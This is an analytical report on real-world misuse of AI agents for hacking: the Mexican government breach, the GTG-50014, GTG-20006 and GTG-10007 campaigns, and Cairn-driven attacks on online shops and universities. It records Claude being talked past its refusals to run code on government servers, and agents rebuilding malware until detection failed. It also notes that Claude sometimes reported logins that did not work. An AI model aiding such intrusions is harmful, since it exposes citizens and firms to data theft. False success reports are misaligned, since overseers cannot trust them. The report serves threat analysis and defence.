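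Gambit's 75 percent is a share of remote commands, while Anthropic's 80 to 90 percent for GTG-1002 is an estimated share of tasks, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Gambit's figure is probably more reliable, because commands are easier to count than tasks, but it leaves out choosing targets, reading stolen files and deciding when to stop.

Even close supervision need not have taken much of the operator's time. If reading and typing took two minutes per prompt, all 1,088 prompts would have taken about 36 hours. At five minutes each, they would have taken about 91 hours, or little more than two working weeks for nine government bodies. Both estimates exclude the preparation in November and whatever the operator did by hand.

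### Claude's objections

At the start of the campaign, Claude recognised the requests as offensive hacking and refused them. It objected in particular to instructions to delete logs and hide the command history, replying that legitimate security testers need to document their actions. It kept refusing when the operator falsely claimed that the work was authorised. The operator then got past its safeguards by other means, and about 40 minutes after its first refusal Claude was helping to run code on a live government server.

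Claude kept objecting after that. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* reports that, according to Eyal Sela, Gambit's director of threat intelligence, Claude questioned whether operations were legitimate, asked for evidence of authorisation and declined to make certain tools throughout the campaign. Anthropic also told Bloomberg that Claude had occasionally refused demands during the attacks.

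Some of the 1,088 prompts were presumably attempts to get past Claude's refusals. These would lower the number of commands per prompt without showing any lack of skill, and the same agent might have needed fewer prompts if it had been willing from the start. Because Claude complied only after the operator had overcome its safeguards, the commands it ran are better evidence of what it could do than of what it was inclined to do.

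### What the operator took

SOCRadar lists what Gambit believes the operator took from each body, and Bloomberg asked most of them for comment.

| Government body | What Gambit reports | Response to Bloomberg |
|---|---|---|
| Federal tax authority | 195 million taxpayer records, 52 million directory records, logins valid across the network | Found no evidence of a breach in its access logs |
| Mexico City civil registry | About 220 million civil records, thousands of employee logins | None |
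| State of Mexico | 15.5 million vehicle records, 3.6 million property-owner records | None |
| Jalisco | 50,000 patient records, 17,000 records of domestic violence victims | Denied a breach |
| National electoral institute | 13,800 voter-card records | Had identified no unauthorised access in recent months |
| Michoacán | 2.28 million property records, 2,000 accounts with readable passwords | None |
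| Monterrey water utility | 3,500 procurement records, 5,000 supplier-bid records | Detected no intrusion in the second half of 2025 |
| Tamaulipas | Control of the system that manages user accounts | None |
| Mexico City health department | Break-in to an email server | Not among the bodies Bloomberg mentioned |

The operator also built a service inside the tax authority's systems that pulled live taxpayer data from several government sources, and a second system that used such data to forge official tax certificates. Thomson Reuters adds that the operator used Claude to try to obtain private keys for e.firma, Mexico's official electronic signature. Someone with such a key could sign documents in another person's name. It isn't known what, if anything, the operator did with the stolen identities.

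The denials don't refute Gambit's account. The tax authority checked its access logs, but an intruder using a stolen login can leave entries that look ordinary, and this operator had asked the agent to delete logs. Jalisco's denial conflicts with the tax authority's, because the state said only federal networks were affected. Monterrey's statement covers a period that ended only days after the campaign began. The electoral institute's answer is harder to dismiss, though the reported theft there was small. Gambit's estimate of tens of millions of voter records refers to what the operator could have taken.

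Some of Gambit's own figures need caution too. Its February announcement gave the number of civil records as 295, whereas the April figure is about 220 million. The announcement may have left out the word "million", but 295 million still wouldn't match the later figure. The 195 million taxpayer records also exceed Mexico's population of about 130 million, so they presumably include companies, dead people and duplicates.

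Gambit put the total size of the theft at 150 gigabytes, and the larger sets of records in the table add up to about 488 million. That is roughly 300 bytes per record, or about 300 characters of plain text, which is enough for a name, an address and a few numbers, but not for a full tax file. The February announcement's description of "detailed tax records" therefore seems overstated, unless the operator had compressed the data heavily.

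Gambit also had a commercial reason to make the breach sound large. It published the research on the day it announced $61 million in funding, and it used the announcement to argue for the kind of recovery planning it promotes. Anthropic investigated and confirmed that a hacker had got past Claude's safeguards, and both AI companies banned accounts. Their statements support the claim that the operator misused the models in this way, but they don't confirm how many records left the agencies' servers.

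The number of records isn't very important for judging the agent's ability, because once an agent has got into a database, copying ten million rows takes little more skill than copying ten thousand. It matters more that the agent ran code on government servers and gained control of them. The recovered commands are much stronger evidence of this than a press statement.

### Old systems and known flaws

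Many of the targets were easy to attack. The operator had 20 exploits, each for a different publicly catalogued software flaw, so defenders could have known about all the flaws. SOCRadar attributes the breach partly to systems that their makers no longer supported, reused passwords, and networks with few internal barriers. These weaknesses, which a competent human could also have exploited, help explain how the operator got in and how one break-in led to hundreds of servers.

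The flaws explain less about the pace of the breach. They were presumably there before the operator arrived, but someone still had to find them, adapt code to each system and make sense of data from 305 servers. One person using two models did this across nine organisations in about seven weeks. The agent's contribution is easiest to see in this work, where the methods were ordinary and there was a great deal to do.

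The Monterrey water utility offers one hint of how the same agent would have done against better defences. Up-to-date software and more careful handling of logins kept the operator from spreading through the utility's network. Ordinary maintenance seems to have made a large difference there, which casts doubt on the February announcement's claim that no amount of investment in prevention would have made the attack impossible. Still, perhaps no investment could have protected every agency completely.

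The nine breached bodies also do not give a success rate, because nobody has published how many organisations the operator tried to enter. The operator was looking for identities wherever they could be found, and may have abandoned difficult targets quickly. The case is therefore strong evidence that Claude Code could break into poorly maintained government systems under frequent human direction, but much weaker evidence of how often it would succeed against an agency chosen at random.

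## Data theft that began with stolen credentials

Unlike the operator in the Mexican case, who had to exploit flaws in servers to get in, the criminals that Anthropic labels GTG-50014 usually logged in with stolen credentials. Credentials are passwords, keys, access tokens and anything else that a system accepts as proof of identity. The criminals then used Claude to get from that first access to something worth stealing. Of the known cases, this is the closest to an ordinary deployment, because a company that gives an agent a login puts it at much the same starting point.

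GTG-50014 is a label for several clusters of operators. Anthropic suspects they were affiliates of ShinyHunters, which Krebs on Security (2025) called a "prolific and amorphous" English-speaking crime group. In May 2025 ShinyHunters began phoning employees to trick them into connecting a malicious app to their company's account with Salesforce, a service that stores customer records. The suspected affiliates in GTG-50014 seem to have had their own tools and routines, so what is true of one may not be true of the others.

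### Where the credentials came from

A French-speaking operator, who went by "frkoo" among other names, used ten rented cloud servers to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for passwords and keys that developers had left in the code. A parallel process supplied stolen access tokens for GitHub, a site where programmers store their code. According to Anthropic, these two sources provided the first credentials for most of the confirmed breaches associated with frkoo.

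Claude may have helped write the code that connected the parts of this system, but the search itself doesn't require a language model. Companies run the same kind of scanner over their own code to catch such mistakes.

Claude can also support a credential-harvesting operation without doing the harvesting. Zach Stanford of Microsoft and Renzon Cruz of Unit 42 analysed the exposed server of Bissa scanner, an operation that had exploited more than 900 systems and collected credentials on a large scale. The operator used Claude Code to understand and fix the operation's code. A member of the research team explained in iTnews' *Attacker embeds Claude Code in mass credential harvesting op* that the operation's own tools did the scanning and exploitation.

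Agents can carry out much of a credential-theft campaign without manual intervention. *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a case that Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, investigated in the second quarter of 2026. An attacker who had compromised an organisation's cloud infrastructure used a coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of agent instructions to plan, build and run a campaign that stole thousands of other parties' credentials in under six hours. The agents managed the scanning and solved problems as they arose. Mandiant's evidence is independent of Anthropic's logs, but it also concerns an attacker who already had access.

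The scan in frkoo's case also affects what we can conclude from the later break-ins. If one app in a thousand contained a working credential, scanning 1.8 million apps would yield 1,800, and the operator could concentrate on the few that opened something valuable. The victims were therefore organisations that had already made at least one serious mistake. A single credential chosen at random might well give an agent no useful access. Anthropic has not published how many credentials the affiliates tried without success, so we can't calculate a success rate.

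### From one credential to wide access

Suppose a firm makes appointment software for dentists, and a developer accidentally leaves an access token in the firm's mobile app. An operator finds the token and gives it to an agent.

The agent first checks what the token opens and finds little beyond the firm's code. It searches the code for more credentials and finds one for the system that releases new versions of the software. That system has the wide permissions its job requires, and the agent uses it to gain administrator privileges. It can then read the database where the firm keeps the dentists' patient lists, so the patients' data is exposed through a supplier even if the dentists did nothing wrong.

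The affiliates often also created new credentials so that they would still have access after the victim cancelled the stolen ones.

Checking a credential is mostly mechanical, and the affiliates tested some of theirs in batches. The later steps are harder to script because every company arranges its systems and permissions differently. Someone has to work out what a half-documented internal service does, which account can change which settings, and where the valuable data is. A skilled human can do this too, but has to take the time to do it again for each new victim.

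### What the reported numbers count

Anthropic gives figures for three compromises that are easy to run together.

| Victim | Starting point | Time | What the operators obtained | Claude's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company's cloud environment | One stolen developer token | About three hours | Full administrative control | Not described separately |
| A software provider | Not stated | About 34 hours, at least for the tokens | Data of roughly 200 customers; over 2,100 sets of access tokens from more than 40 organisations | Nearly all of the work |
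| Another software provider | A flaw in its web software | Not stated | Data of thousands of customers | Help with reconnaissance, privileged tokens and tools for bulk export |

Three hours is fast for an intrusion. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* describes a comparable one in which attackers who used language models got from a developer's machine to full administration of a cloud environment in under 72 hours. That could be up to 24 times as long, but the different starting points may account for much of the difference. A developer's token can carry very broad permissions or hardly any, and Anthropic doesn't say what access the token in the three-hour intrusion gave at first. The three hours also exclude the time it took to obtain the token.

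The operators copied the 2,100 sets of tokens from a session store, where software keeps track of who is logged in. The tokens were for Azure AD, Microsoft's service for managing company accounts. Such tokens can let an attacker use cloud services as a legitimate user without knowing the password (Shao, 2026, *Anthropic report says AI agents could make more companies worth hacking*).

That is about 62 sets an hour, but it isn't a rate of break-ins, because anyone who can read a session store can copy many tokens at once. The total depends mainly on how many people had logged in. Anthropic's figure of more than 40 organisations counts those whose tokens were in the store. It doesn't show whether the operators then entered those organisations' own systems, although the tokens might have let them.

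Stealing from 200 customers at once doesn't require an agent either, because stolen access tokens can give thieves access to many companies' records. *ShinyHunters claims 1.5 billion Salesforce records stolen in Drift hacks* (Dissent, 2025) reports that in September 2025 the group claimed to have taken records from 760 companies by using stolen tokens for Drift, a tool that those companies had connected to Salesforce. Extortionists have a reason to exaggerate, but even a quarter of that number would be close to the 200 in Anthropic's case.

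More agent work also didn't mean more victims in the table's two breaches of software providers. Claude did nearly all the work in the theft from 200 customers but had more of a supporting role in the theft from thousands. The number of downstream victims probably depends mostly on how many customers the breached provider has and how well it separates their data.

### What the operators left to the agent

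Anthropic reports that the operators gave the agent general goals, such as using a credential for a particular organisation or retrieving data from a broad set of targets. According to Anthropic, the agent then examined the environment, wrote and ran scripts, summarised the results and repeated this until it had completed the task. Anthropic calls this "vibe hacking", the term it had used for the GTG-2002 campaign. Shao adds that when an approach failed, the operators told Claude to keep trying other tactics until one succeeded. Some of the agent's persistence therefore came from a brief human instruction.

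Anthropic thinks that very often the operator may not have understood the victim's systems and left the specifics to the agent. If so, the agent must have found the route from the first login to the data, because the operator couldn't have supplied it. In the Mexican case, by contrast, the operator typed a prompt for every five commands, so he or she may have steered the agent more.

The "may" is important because investigators can only infer what an operator understands from what the operator types, and a person who gives short orders may know a great deal. Anthropic also doesn't support its claim of "nearly all of the work" with timings, as it did for GTG-1002, or with counts of prompts and commands like those Gambit recovered in Mexico. The claim is plausible but less well documented than the equivalent claims about those two campaigns.

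The operator was unfamiliar with the environment, but Claude's training had probably covered its general layout. Many companies rent their cloud systems from a few large providers, which publish thousands of pages of documentation. That documentation doesn't include how this particular company named its databases, which accounts had more permissions than they should, or where somebody had left a password, so the agent had to discover those things after it logged in.

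Programmers ask for something quite similar when they point a coding agent at a large codebase that nobody has explained to it. Ordinary work may therefore reveal this part of an agent's exploitation ability, but not its skill at breaking into a server. Requests to log in with valid credentials and fetch data can also look like ordinary administration, much as GPT-4.1's summaries of Mexican servers did.

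### What the operators kept

Across the cyber operations it investigated, Anthropic found that people were still heavily involved in choosing targets, reviewing results and making money from what they stole. In GTG-50014, the operators could log in only where they had a working credential, so their choice of victims depended partly on luck, but they still had to decide which potential victims to pursue.

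The attackers made money in several ways. They took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and published it on a website to pressure the victim into paying. At an energy company, they claimed that they could remotely control customers' home electric vehicle chargers. Frkoo ran a shop for stolen payment cards, with a map of the victims' addresses, on a web domain that imitated the French national police. One attacker claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two companies that the same attacker had infiltrated and extorted.

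An agent might have been able to handle the extortion too, since Claude had already set ransom amounts and written the ransom notes in the GTG-2002 campaign. The operators may have handled it themselves because it was where they got paid, or because they didn't trust the agent to negotiate.

Anthropic places GTG-50014 among its most autonomous cases, in which agents worked on several victims in parallel for hours or days with minimal human input. In the same month, however, Google's analysts said they had "not yet observed" attackers using fully autonomous pipelines against real targets, according to Help Net Security. Both accounts could be right if a fully autonomous pipeline is one in which nobody picks the victims or checks the results. Google's finding may also have soon become outdated. In November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers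 as increasingly moving from basic prompting to autonomous frameworks with several agents.

More autonomy didn't reliably mean more harm. Anthropic notes that a human directed every step of the operations behind several of the most serious compromises in its report. Autonomy mainly reduced the labour and skill each attack required, which made smaller or less promising victims worth attacking.

### Attacks run on victims' AI keys

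The affiliates also stole API keys from several victims and switched to those keys to run the agents for their own attacks. Companies that build software on a language model connect to it with an API key, which the model's provider uses to identify which customer to bill.

The affiliates used one stolen key for roughly three weeks, while they broke into a French retail chain, probed an identity platform and kept attacking a non-profit whose systems they had already breached. Frkoo also continued to develop the card shop during this time. According to Anthropic, a thief benefits because the key can be resold, somebody else pays for the computing, and the activity appears to come from the key's owner. All the keys came from customers' systems, and the affiliates did not compromise Anthropic's own.

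METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, lost a key that an attacker then used for about three weeks, consuming credits that METR valued at about $600,000. Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* does not link that theft to GTG-50014, despite the similar length of time. It also reports that Google found the average advertised price of an AI account more than doubled during 2026. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) says Mandiant has seen victims face fraudulent cloud bills of hundreds of thousands of dollars.

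Keys like these are often stored alongside other useful credentials. Microsoft (2026) investigated attacks on three kinds of AI system inside companies, including a gateway that connects a company's applications to models. Such systems combine credentials, access to data and the ability to run programs, and the attackers wanted both the credentials and the computing power.

Anthropic says the operators switched their work to the victims' AI keys, so this isn't evidence that an agent would seek out computing power for itself. But an agent that can search a company's systems for ordinary credentials could probably find AI keys the same way.

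The stolen keys also make Anthropic's record of the case less complete. Requests an attacker makes with a stolen key arrive under the customer's name, mixed in with the customer's own, and banning the attacker's account doesn't stop them. Anthropic evidently recognised some of this traffic, since it described three weeks of it, but it may have missed more.

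## Espionage operations that ran partly unattended

The affiliates in GTG-50014 wanted to break in, copy data and start extortion, and their agents worked for hours or days at a time. Spies usually need longer, because a ministry's email is worth reading for months, and they have to keep their access while defenders look for them. Two espionage cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report are therefore better evidence of how long agents can keep an operation going. Parts of both operations ran unattended, but they relied on schedules, files and instructions that people had set up.

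### GTG-20006: rebuilding detected malware

Anthropic links GTG-20006 to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that Western intelligence agencies attribute to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. The link has some outside support, since Microsoft had connected one of GTG-20006's methods, hijacking hotel Wi-Fi, to a sub-group of Midnight Blizzard (Martin, 2026, *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*). The Russian embassy in Washington did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic disrupts bioweapons research efforts, Russian hacking, Chinese Claude misuse*.

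The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, including ministries, embassies, think tanks and defence companies. This figure includes organisations that appeared only in the group's planning or reconnaissance, so it isn't a count of break-ins. "More than 20" is also a low minimum, because Anthropic says elsewhere that the group scanned systems at more than two dozen Ukrainian government organisations alone.

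Spies have traditionally used a piece of malware until security companies learned to recognise it, and then their programmers had to change or replace it. GTG-20006 gave much of this work to agents. Some agents monitored whether security products detected the group's malware. When a product did, agents modified the malware, rebuilt it and checked it again. The group designed them to repeat this until no product detected the new version, which then went onto temporary servers, ready for use against victims.

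Programmers similarly have coding agents change a program, run its tests and try again until the tests pass. The group's agents used the security product's verdict as the test. This probably helps explain why the group could leave them alone, since the next check would have exposed a false claim of success.

Anthropic doesn't say how long the cycle ran, how many versions it produced or how often it failed. The report's dates, December 2025 to August 2026, cover all its cases, not just this one. Anthropic wrote that capable attackers could now, "at least in theory", get past detections faster than defenders could deploy them, but it didn't claim to have measured this.

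The security company ReversingLabs received five builds of a stager, a small program that loads the main malware, within 25 days. Each build had a different hash, the digital fingerprint defenders use to recognise a known file. When the company compared the files for similarity, it found only two variants of the code, so some of the rebuilds probably changed little. A human programmer could also produce a build about every five days, and ReversingLabs acknowledged that it can't tell from its data whether AI produced them. There may also have been builds it never received.

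ReversingLabs says it had identified and classified the malware weeks before Anthropic published its report, so others may still detect a version that evades the products the agents were monitoring.

Russian hackers could already replace exposed malware quickly. Shields (2025), of Google's threat-intelligence group, reported that COLDRIVER, another Russian state group, was using new malware five days after a public report exposed its old malware in May 2025. He couldn't tell how long the replacement had been in development, so COLDRIVER may have had it ready before the exposure. If so, GTG-20006 may benefit from its agents mainly because it no longer needs to keep replacements in reserve or programmers on hand to write them.

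### Scheduled jobs and completed thefts

GTG-20006 also had scheduled jobs that renewed stolen access tokens and copied files from victims' cloud storage with no human involved. Once written, such a job may need little from a language model, because an ordinary script can renew a token every hour. Anthropic doesn't say whether Claude took part in each run or only helped write the code. If it only helped write the code, the jobs are evidence that the operation could run unattended, but not that Claude could make decisions on its own.

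The group's phishing, which tricked people into giving up access to their accounts, probably required more judgement. Agents researched and registered web addresses, set up servers, sent the emails and watched for people who fell for them. The human intervened mainly to refine workflows by editing "skills", which are files of reusable instructions for Claude Code.

Anthropic reports several completed thefts:

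| Victim | What the group took |
|---|---|
| A North African government technology authority | More than 300,000 national identity records; registry data on over half a million companies |
| At least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office and a military education institute | Mail records |
| At least two makers of drone components | Bulk exports of their mailboxes |
| The owner of a drone vision system | The complete software development kit |

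The group then spent several days using Claude to work out how the drone vision system was built. It recovered the list of hardware components, the suppliers and details of an unannounced product. This was skilled engineering work, and it made the stolen software much more useful to a foreign military.

It is less clear how much of the stealing Claude did unattended. According to Anthropic, the group used AI to extract and organise hundreds of gigabytes of data, and Claude ran commands on victims' systems, collected logins and moved through networks under the group's direction. But Anthropic doesn't say how the group and Claude divided the work in each theft. The North African intrusion began with stolen VPN credentials, as many of GTG-50014's intrusions did, and a human may have closely directed everything that followed.

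### GTG-10007: a team of agents in Changsha

GTG-10007 was a group of Chinese-speaking operators who probably lived in Changsha, in Hunan province. Two were undergraduates studying computer and communication engineering. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* says these two ran the group's search for software flaws, but Anthropic attributes the search to the whole group. At least one of the students had interned at the Chinese security company Sangfor and was interviewing for a job in offensive operations at another, QiAnXin. The case therefore isn't good evidence of what agents can do for people without training.

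The group targeted roughly fifty organisations, and Anthropic describes three compromises. The operators took hundreds of megabytes of students' personal data from an education-technology company. At a retailer, they reached internal machines and showed they could change the live systems. They also retrieved citizens' names, phone numbers and home addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia. These numbers don't give a reliable success rate, because Anthropic may have described only the most notable compromises, and the group may never have tried to enter some of the fifty.

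The group used what Anthropic calls "agent swarms" for reconnaissance and for work inside networks. A lead agent divided a job into parts and assigned them to many subagents, which worked at the same time. This lets one operator cover more targets, and each subagent has to keep track of only its own part, but it doesn't by itself keep an operation going for longer.

The group's document collection came closest to running by itself. Thirteen agents worked on a schedule, finding and downloading material such as American military contract notices and social media posts. Another workflow summarised and scored the material, then delivered the results to a portal for readers. Anthropic cites these agents as an example of work with no human in the loop. But the material was publicly accessible, and the agents didn't break into anyone's network, though they did get around measures meant to block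 bots. Many businesses could use agents to watch competitors' websites in a similar way. The collection is good evidence that agents can keep up a dull task on a schedule, but it doesn't show much about their ability to exploit vulnerabilities.

### Possible flaws and validated ones

The group's search for software flaws was far more demanding. The group wanted zero-days, which are flaws that a product's maker doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed. An agent examined the software of a network device, such as a firewall, and suggested where it might be vulnerable. The workflow then produced exploit code for a suspected flaw, tested it on a copy of the product in the group's lab, and revised it until it worked.

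Anthropic's findings about this research are easy to run together, but they differ a good deal in strength.

| Result | Amount | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Possible unknown flaws in network appliances | More than a dozen in one month, from one workflow | None stated |
| Unknown flaws in a major security product | "Multiple" | Validated by the group in its own lab |
| Working exploits for network and security appliances | Several families of appliance | Probably tested in the group's lab |
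| Attempts to exploit the same appliances at government organisations | Multiple organisations | No success reported |

The first figure is the most striking but also the least certain, because a possible flaw may turn out to be the model's mistake, a flaw already reported, or a real one that no attacker can reach. The group evidently knew about this problem, because it told the agents to require evidence.

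The validated flaws are stronger evidence, since exploit code either works on the test copy or it doesn't. But the group validated them itself, and Anthropic doesn't mention any confirmation from the product's maker. A product in a customer's network may also have defences around it that the lab copy lacked.

The Hacker News' *Claude Used to Automate Exploitation and Data Theft Across Multiple Victims* (2026) describes the group as maintaining a programme to produce working exploits for previously unknown flaws in appliances. The group certainly aimed to do this, but Anthropic doesn't say how many of the working exploits relied on an unknown flaw, or how many of the dozen or so possible flaws led to a working exploit.

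The workflow produced those possible flaws over a month, the longest period that Anthropic gives for any automated work in these two cases. Anthropic describes the workflow as "iterating continuously", and says the group's research and collection kept running while their owners were away. The workflow may still have consisted of hundreds of short searches, each starting afresh with the same instructions and some saved notes, rather than one agent pursuing a single line of thought for a month. It is also unclear how often somebody restarted or corrected the workflow.

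### The saved files

A language model by itself retains nothing between sessions. If an agent finds a working login in one session, a new session won't have it unless the harness supplies it. GTG-10007 saved its target lists, stolen credentials, standing instructions and the state of each intrusion so that a new session could resume in the middle of a campaign.

The files also changed what the agents did next. The reconnaissance workflow saved each round's findings to memory and used them to expand the set of targets for the next sweep. In the search for flaws, the agent compared its hypotheses with a growing knowledge base and earlier examples of exploit code. The operation could therefore accumulate knowledge over weeks even though the model itself was not learning.

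The operators seem to have decided that the operation needed this memory and built it into the workflows. Anthropic says they configured the workflows for finding flaws, and the instructions to the agents included using the project's memory. Claude may have written much of the code, since the group also used it as an engineer, and the agents produced many of the notes as they worked. This case doesn't show whether an agent could build an equivalent without such help.

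Saved notes can also carry mistakes forward. In the GTG-1002 campaign, Claude sometimes reported logins that didn't work. If an agent saved a false report like that, every later session might rely on it until an action based on it failed. The instruction to require evidence may have reduced this risk in the search for flaws, but Anthropic gives no error rate for the group's saved notes.

### Where humans still acted

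The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* summarises Anthropic's finding that humans were often overseers rather than hands-on operators. That description fits some parts of the two operations better than others.

People kept most of the control over targets. Anthropic says a human made each targeting decision when GTG-20006 used Claude to carry out operations inside victims' networks. The group's scheduled jobs also put it at the most autonomous end of Anthropic's range, so a single label for the whole operation would be misleading. GTG-10007 delegated a little more, because its reconnaissance started from sectors of interest and then expanded its own list of targets, whereas humans selected the targets in GTG-1002. Adding an organisation to a scanning list is still a much smaller decision than breaking into it.

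GTG-10007's operators spent most of their time developing tools and reading the workflows' output. They also took part in intrusions when an automated workflow had found a way in, or when they had gained access through weak or stolen credentials or an exposed management page. Claude then listed the machines on the network, collected credentials and data, and used what it had found to reach the next machine.

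Anthropic says the group did this hands-on work only against victims in China, although the automated workflows targeted organisations around the world. That is hard to reconcile with the citizen records from Southeast Asia, and Anthropic doesn't explain how the group got them. An automated workflow may have retrieved them, which would make this the clearest unattended theft from an organisation in the GTG-10007 case. Or the records may have been so poorly protected that nobody had to enter the agency's network.

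GTG-20006's operator also repaired the workflows, editing the skills when they needed refining. A phishing workflow might stop working, for example, because a hosting company had changed its sign-up form. If repairs were needed once a month rather than every morning, that would suggest the agents can keep an operation going for long periods alone, but Anthropic published no count of them.

### Autonomy and harm

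The two espionage cases fit the caveat raised about GTG-50014, that humans directed every step of several of the worst compromises. Anthropic calls autonomy and harm "separate axes", since autonomy increases an operation's speed and scale but other factors also determine how severe the damage is. GTG-10007's thirteen collection agents gathered public documents without human involvement, while GTG-20006 took the identity records of more than 300,000 people with a human choosing each target.

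Autonomy is also an imperfect measure of ability. An operator may make decisions that the agent could have made, as with GTG-1002's approval points. A job that renewed a stolen token every hour for a year would look far more autonomous but take almost no skill.

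## Intrusions from short instructions and how often they succeeded

The espionage groups' agents worked unattended mostly on jobs that people had divided into steps and scheduled. In September 2026 a Chinese-speaking hacker asked agents for a whole break-in at once, in fewer than 100 Chinese characters, about a short paragraph of English. By mid-October the agents had tried more than 1,200 websites and broken into more than 100. Unlike most of the earlier cases, this one includes a count of failures, so we can estimate a success rate.

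The hacker used Cairn, the open-source platform whose exposed control panels let Snorre Fagerland of NorForge watch the attacks. PYMNTS's *Hackers Use AI Agents to Do Hacking for Them* (2026) quotes NorForge as saying that an operator supplies a target and an objective, and Cairn coordinates agents that investigate the target, look for weaknesses and try to break in. Help Net Security's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (2026) explains that the agents work in a loop. The model reviews the facts it has confirmed, picks one action and runs it, and Cairn records the result as a new fact. The loop ends when the model decides it has met the goal, when it runs out of options or when the operator stops it. Nothing in this loop is specific to hacking, and Cairn's author has said they did not intend it for harmful attacks.

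### The campaign against online shops

The campaign began on 25 September and targeted shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. According to TechRadar's *Chinese hacker hits over 100 company websites using AI agents*, the agents had to find a way to run code on a site without signing in, and they tried a few well-known kinds of flaw. iXBT adds that they were then to install a small program that would let the hacker return. Fagerland thinks the hacker wanted lasting access to the shops and their payment systems.

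In Reuters' full story, which NDTV republished, Fagerland estimated that the campaign had used roughly $5,000 worth of model use. Using the round numbers, the rates are:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 100 ÷ 1,200 | 8.3 percent |
| Model cost per attempt | $5,000 ÷ 1,200 | $4.17 |
| Model cost per success | $5,000 ÷ 100 | $50 |

NorForge counted attack projects rather than websites. It tracked 1,269 projects by three groups of hackers, 1,139 of them in this campaign, according to Lowyat.NET's *Hackers Use AI Agents To Make Over 1,200 Break-In Attempts*. Dividing 100 successes by 1,139 projects gives 8.8 percent. NorForge's average across the groups was about 10 percent, but the groups had different aims. These rates are all close enough that "about 8 percent" is a fair summary. Some of the latest attempts may still have been running when Reuters counted,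 which would make the true rate slightly higher.

The successful intrusions took just under 23 hours on average, and one project ran for more than five days. Help Net Security's *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (2026) gives the 23-hour average for successes only, while TechRadar applies it to every attempt, including those the agents gave up on. A hundred successes at 23 hours each come to 2,300 hours of work in a campaign that had lasted about 500 hours, so the agents must have been working on four or five of the eventual successes at any one time. If the failures took just as long, about 55 attempts were running at once, or four on each of the hacker's 14 control panels. One person working by hand couldn't have handled either workload.

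The cost estimate is less reliable than the count of sites. NorForge had no usage data, and the $5,000 covers only the models, according to Báo Gia Lai's *Tin tặc dùng AI xâm nhập website*. If every attempt had lasted 23 hours, $5,000 would have bought 27,600 hours of agent work at 18 cents an hour. That is very cheap, so perhaps many failed attempts were shorter or the estimate is too low. Even at five times the estimated cost, a break-in would have cost $250, which a criminal might recover from a small shop.

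Reuters described the software as a mixture of DeepSeek and Claude Code. If Fagerland's reading of the component's name is right, Claude Code was only the harness, and the model was DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which is built to be cheap. The 8 percent would then reflect how that model performs in a good harness and would be almost no evidence about Claude.

### What counted as a break-in

An attack in this campaign counted as a success when the agents reached the hacker's goal, and in Cairn the model itself determines when that has happened. Some of the 100 successes could be false, because Claude reported logins that didn't work in the GTG-1002 campaign and a cheaper model may well make similar mistakes. Fagerland could follow the attacks as they happened, which should have exposed the more obvious errors, but iXBT notes that the news site The Next Web could not independently confirm all the intrusions.

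Only four of the more than 100 victims have confirmed an intrusion. Deere told Reuters that it had taken "necessary remediation actions", SharkNinja acknowledged a hack, and two smaller businesses said that they had been compromised. Cummins was still investigating, and the other victims in the Cairn data didn't reply. Their silence isn't a denial, and a small shop may not know that anything happened.

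The sites were also less important than the company names suggest. SharkNinja said the hackers had reached a standalone site that held only product support information. The possible Cummins break-in was at a supplier's website. Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker took from any of the victims. The campaign is therefore good evidence that agents can gain initial access to many poorly protected websites, but much weaker evidence that they can get from there to a large company's internal network or steal anything valuable.

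Gambit Security found that the operator of a different Cairn campaign, who combined Cairn with two other open-source harnesses, had compromised at least 27 companies, most or all of them online retailers. The operator stole more than 600,000 unexpired payment card records and planted software that copies card details as customers type them. Gambit based its findings on data from the attacker's server, as it had in the Mexican case.

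### Trying another way in

An ordinary scanning program can also try 1,200 websites, and it costs less. The agents differed in what they did after their first attempts failed. In one case Fagerland described, they found no weakness in a big company's public application, then searched digital records for the company's other systems and found a control panel open to the internet. They noticed a subtle flaw in how the panel processed data, and after hours of trial and error they reported that they could run commands on the server. Fagerland, who has worked in security for nearly three decades, said it was "not script kiddie stuff", meaning it was beyond amateurs who only run other people's tools.

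Amazon's security researchers described a longer example, which Help Net Security reports in detail. In September 2026 an operator gave Cairn a list of addresses belonging to universities in East Asia, with the goal "obtain shell access", meaning the ability to run commands on a machine. At one university the agents worked unsuccessfully for about 16 hours on a database server that accepted connections without a password. They also collected about 80 real usernames from staff directories, laboratory websites and research papers, and spent more than six hours trying over 30,000 combinations of usernames and passwords, also without success.

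The agents then turned to an open-source application for analysing medical images. They found a previously unreported flaw in it and went from exploring the application to writing files on the server in about 11 minutes. In a later session, they used the same flaw to take full control of the machine.

This flaw is stronger evidence of exploitation ability than those GTG-10007 validated in its own laboratory, because the agents found and used it on a live server. But a research group's imaging software was probably a much easier target than a commercial firewall. The first 22 hours are also hard to interpret, because a skilled human might have given up on the database after an hour and found the imaging application the same morning. The agents' persistence made up for what may have been poor judgement about where to look, and it costs the operator only a few dollars a day.

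The human operator did step in for one session, giving the agents a connection into a second university that ran the same software and telling them to attack other machines there. Amazon thinks the attacker had used the new flaw to set up that connection.

### What came with the short instructions

An agent given a short instruction can still have received a lot of help. Unit 42 studied a fourth set of Cairn attacks, which it labels CL-STA-1238 and attributes with moderate confidence to Chinese intelligence collection. The operators often typed little more than a domain name and a one-line goal, but they were using a modified version of Cairn with a package of exploitation skills that the public version lacks. For one target, a supplier of semiconductor equipment, they also loaded addresses of VPN gateways, group names and shared passwords before the agents started. The agents might not have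 found that information themselves.

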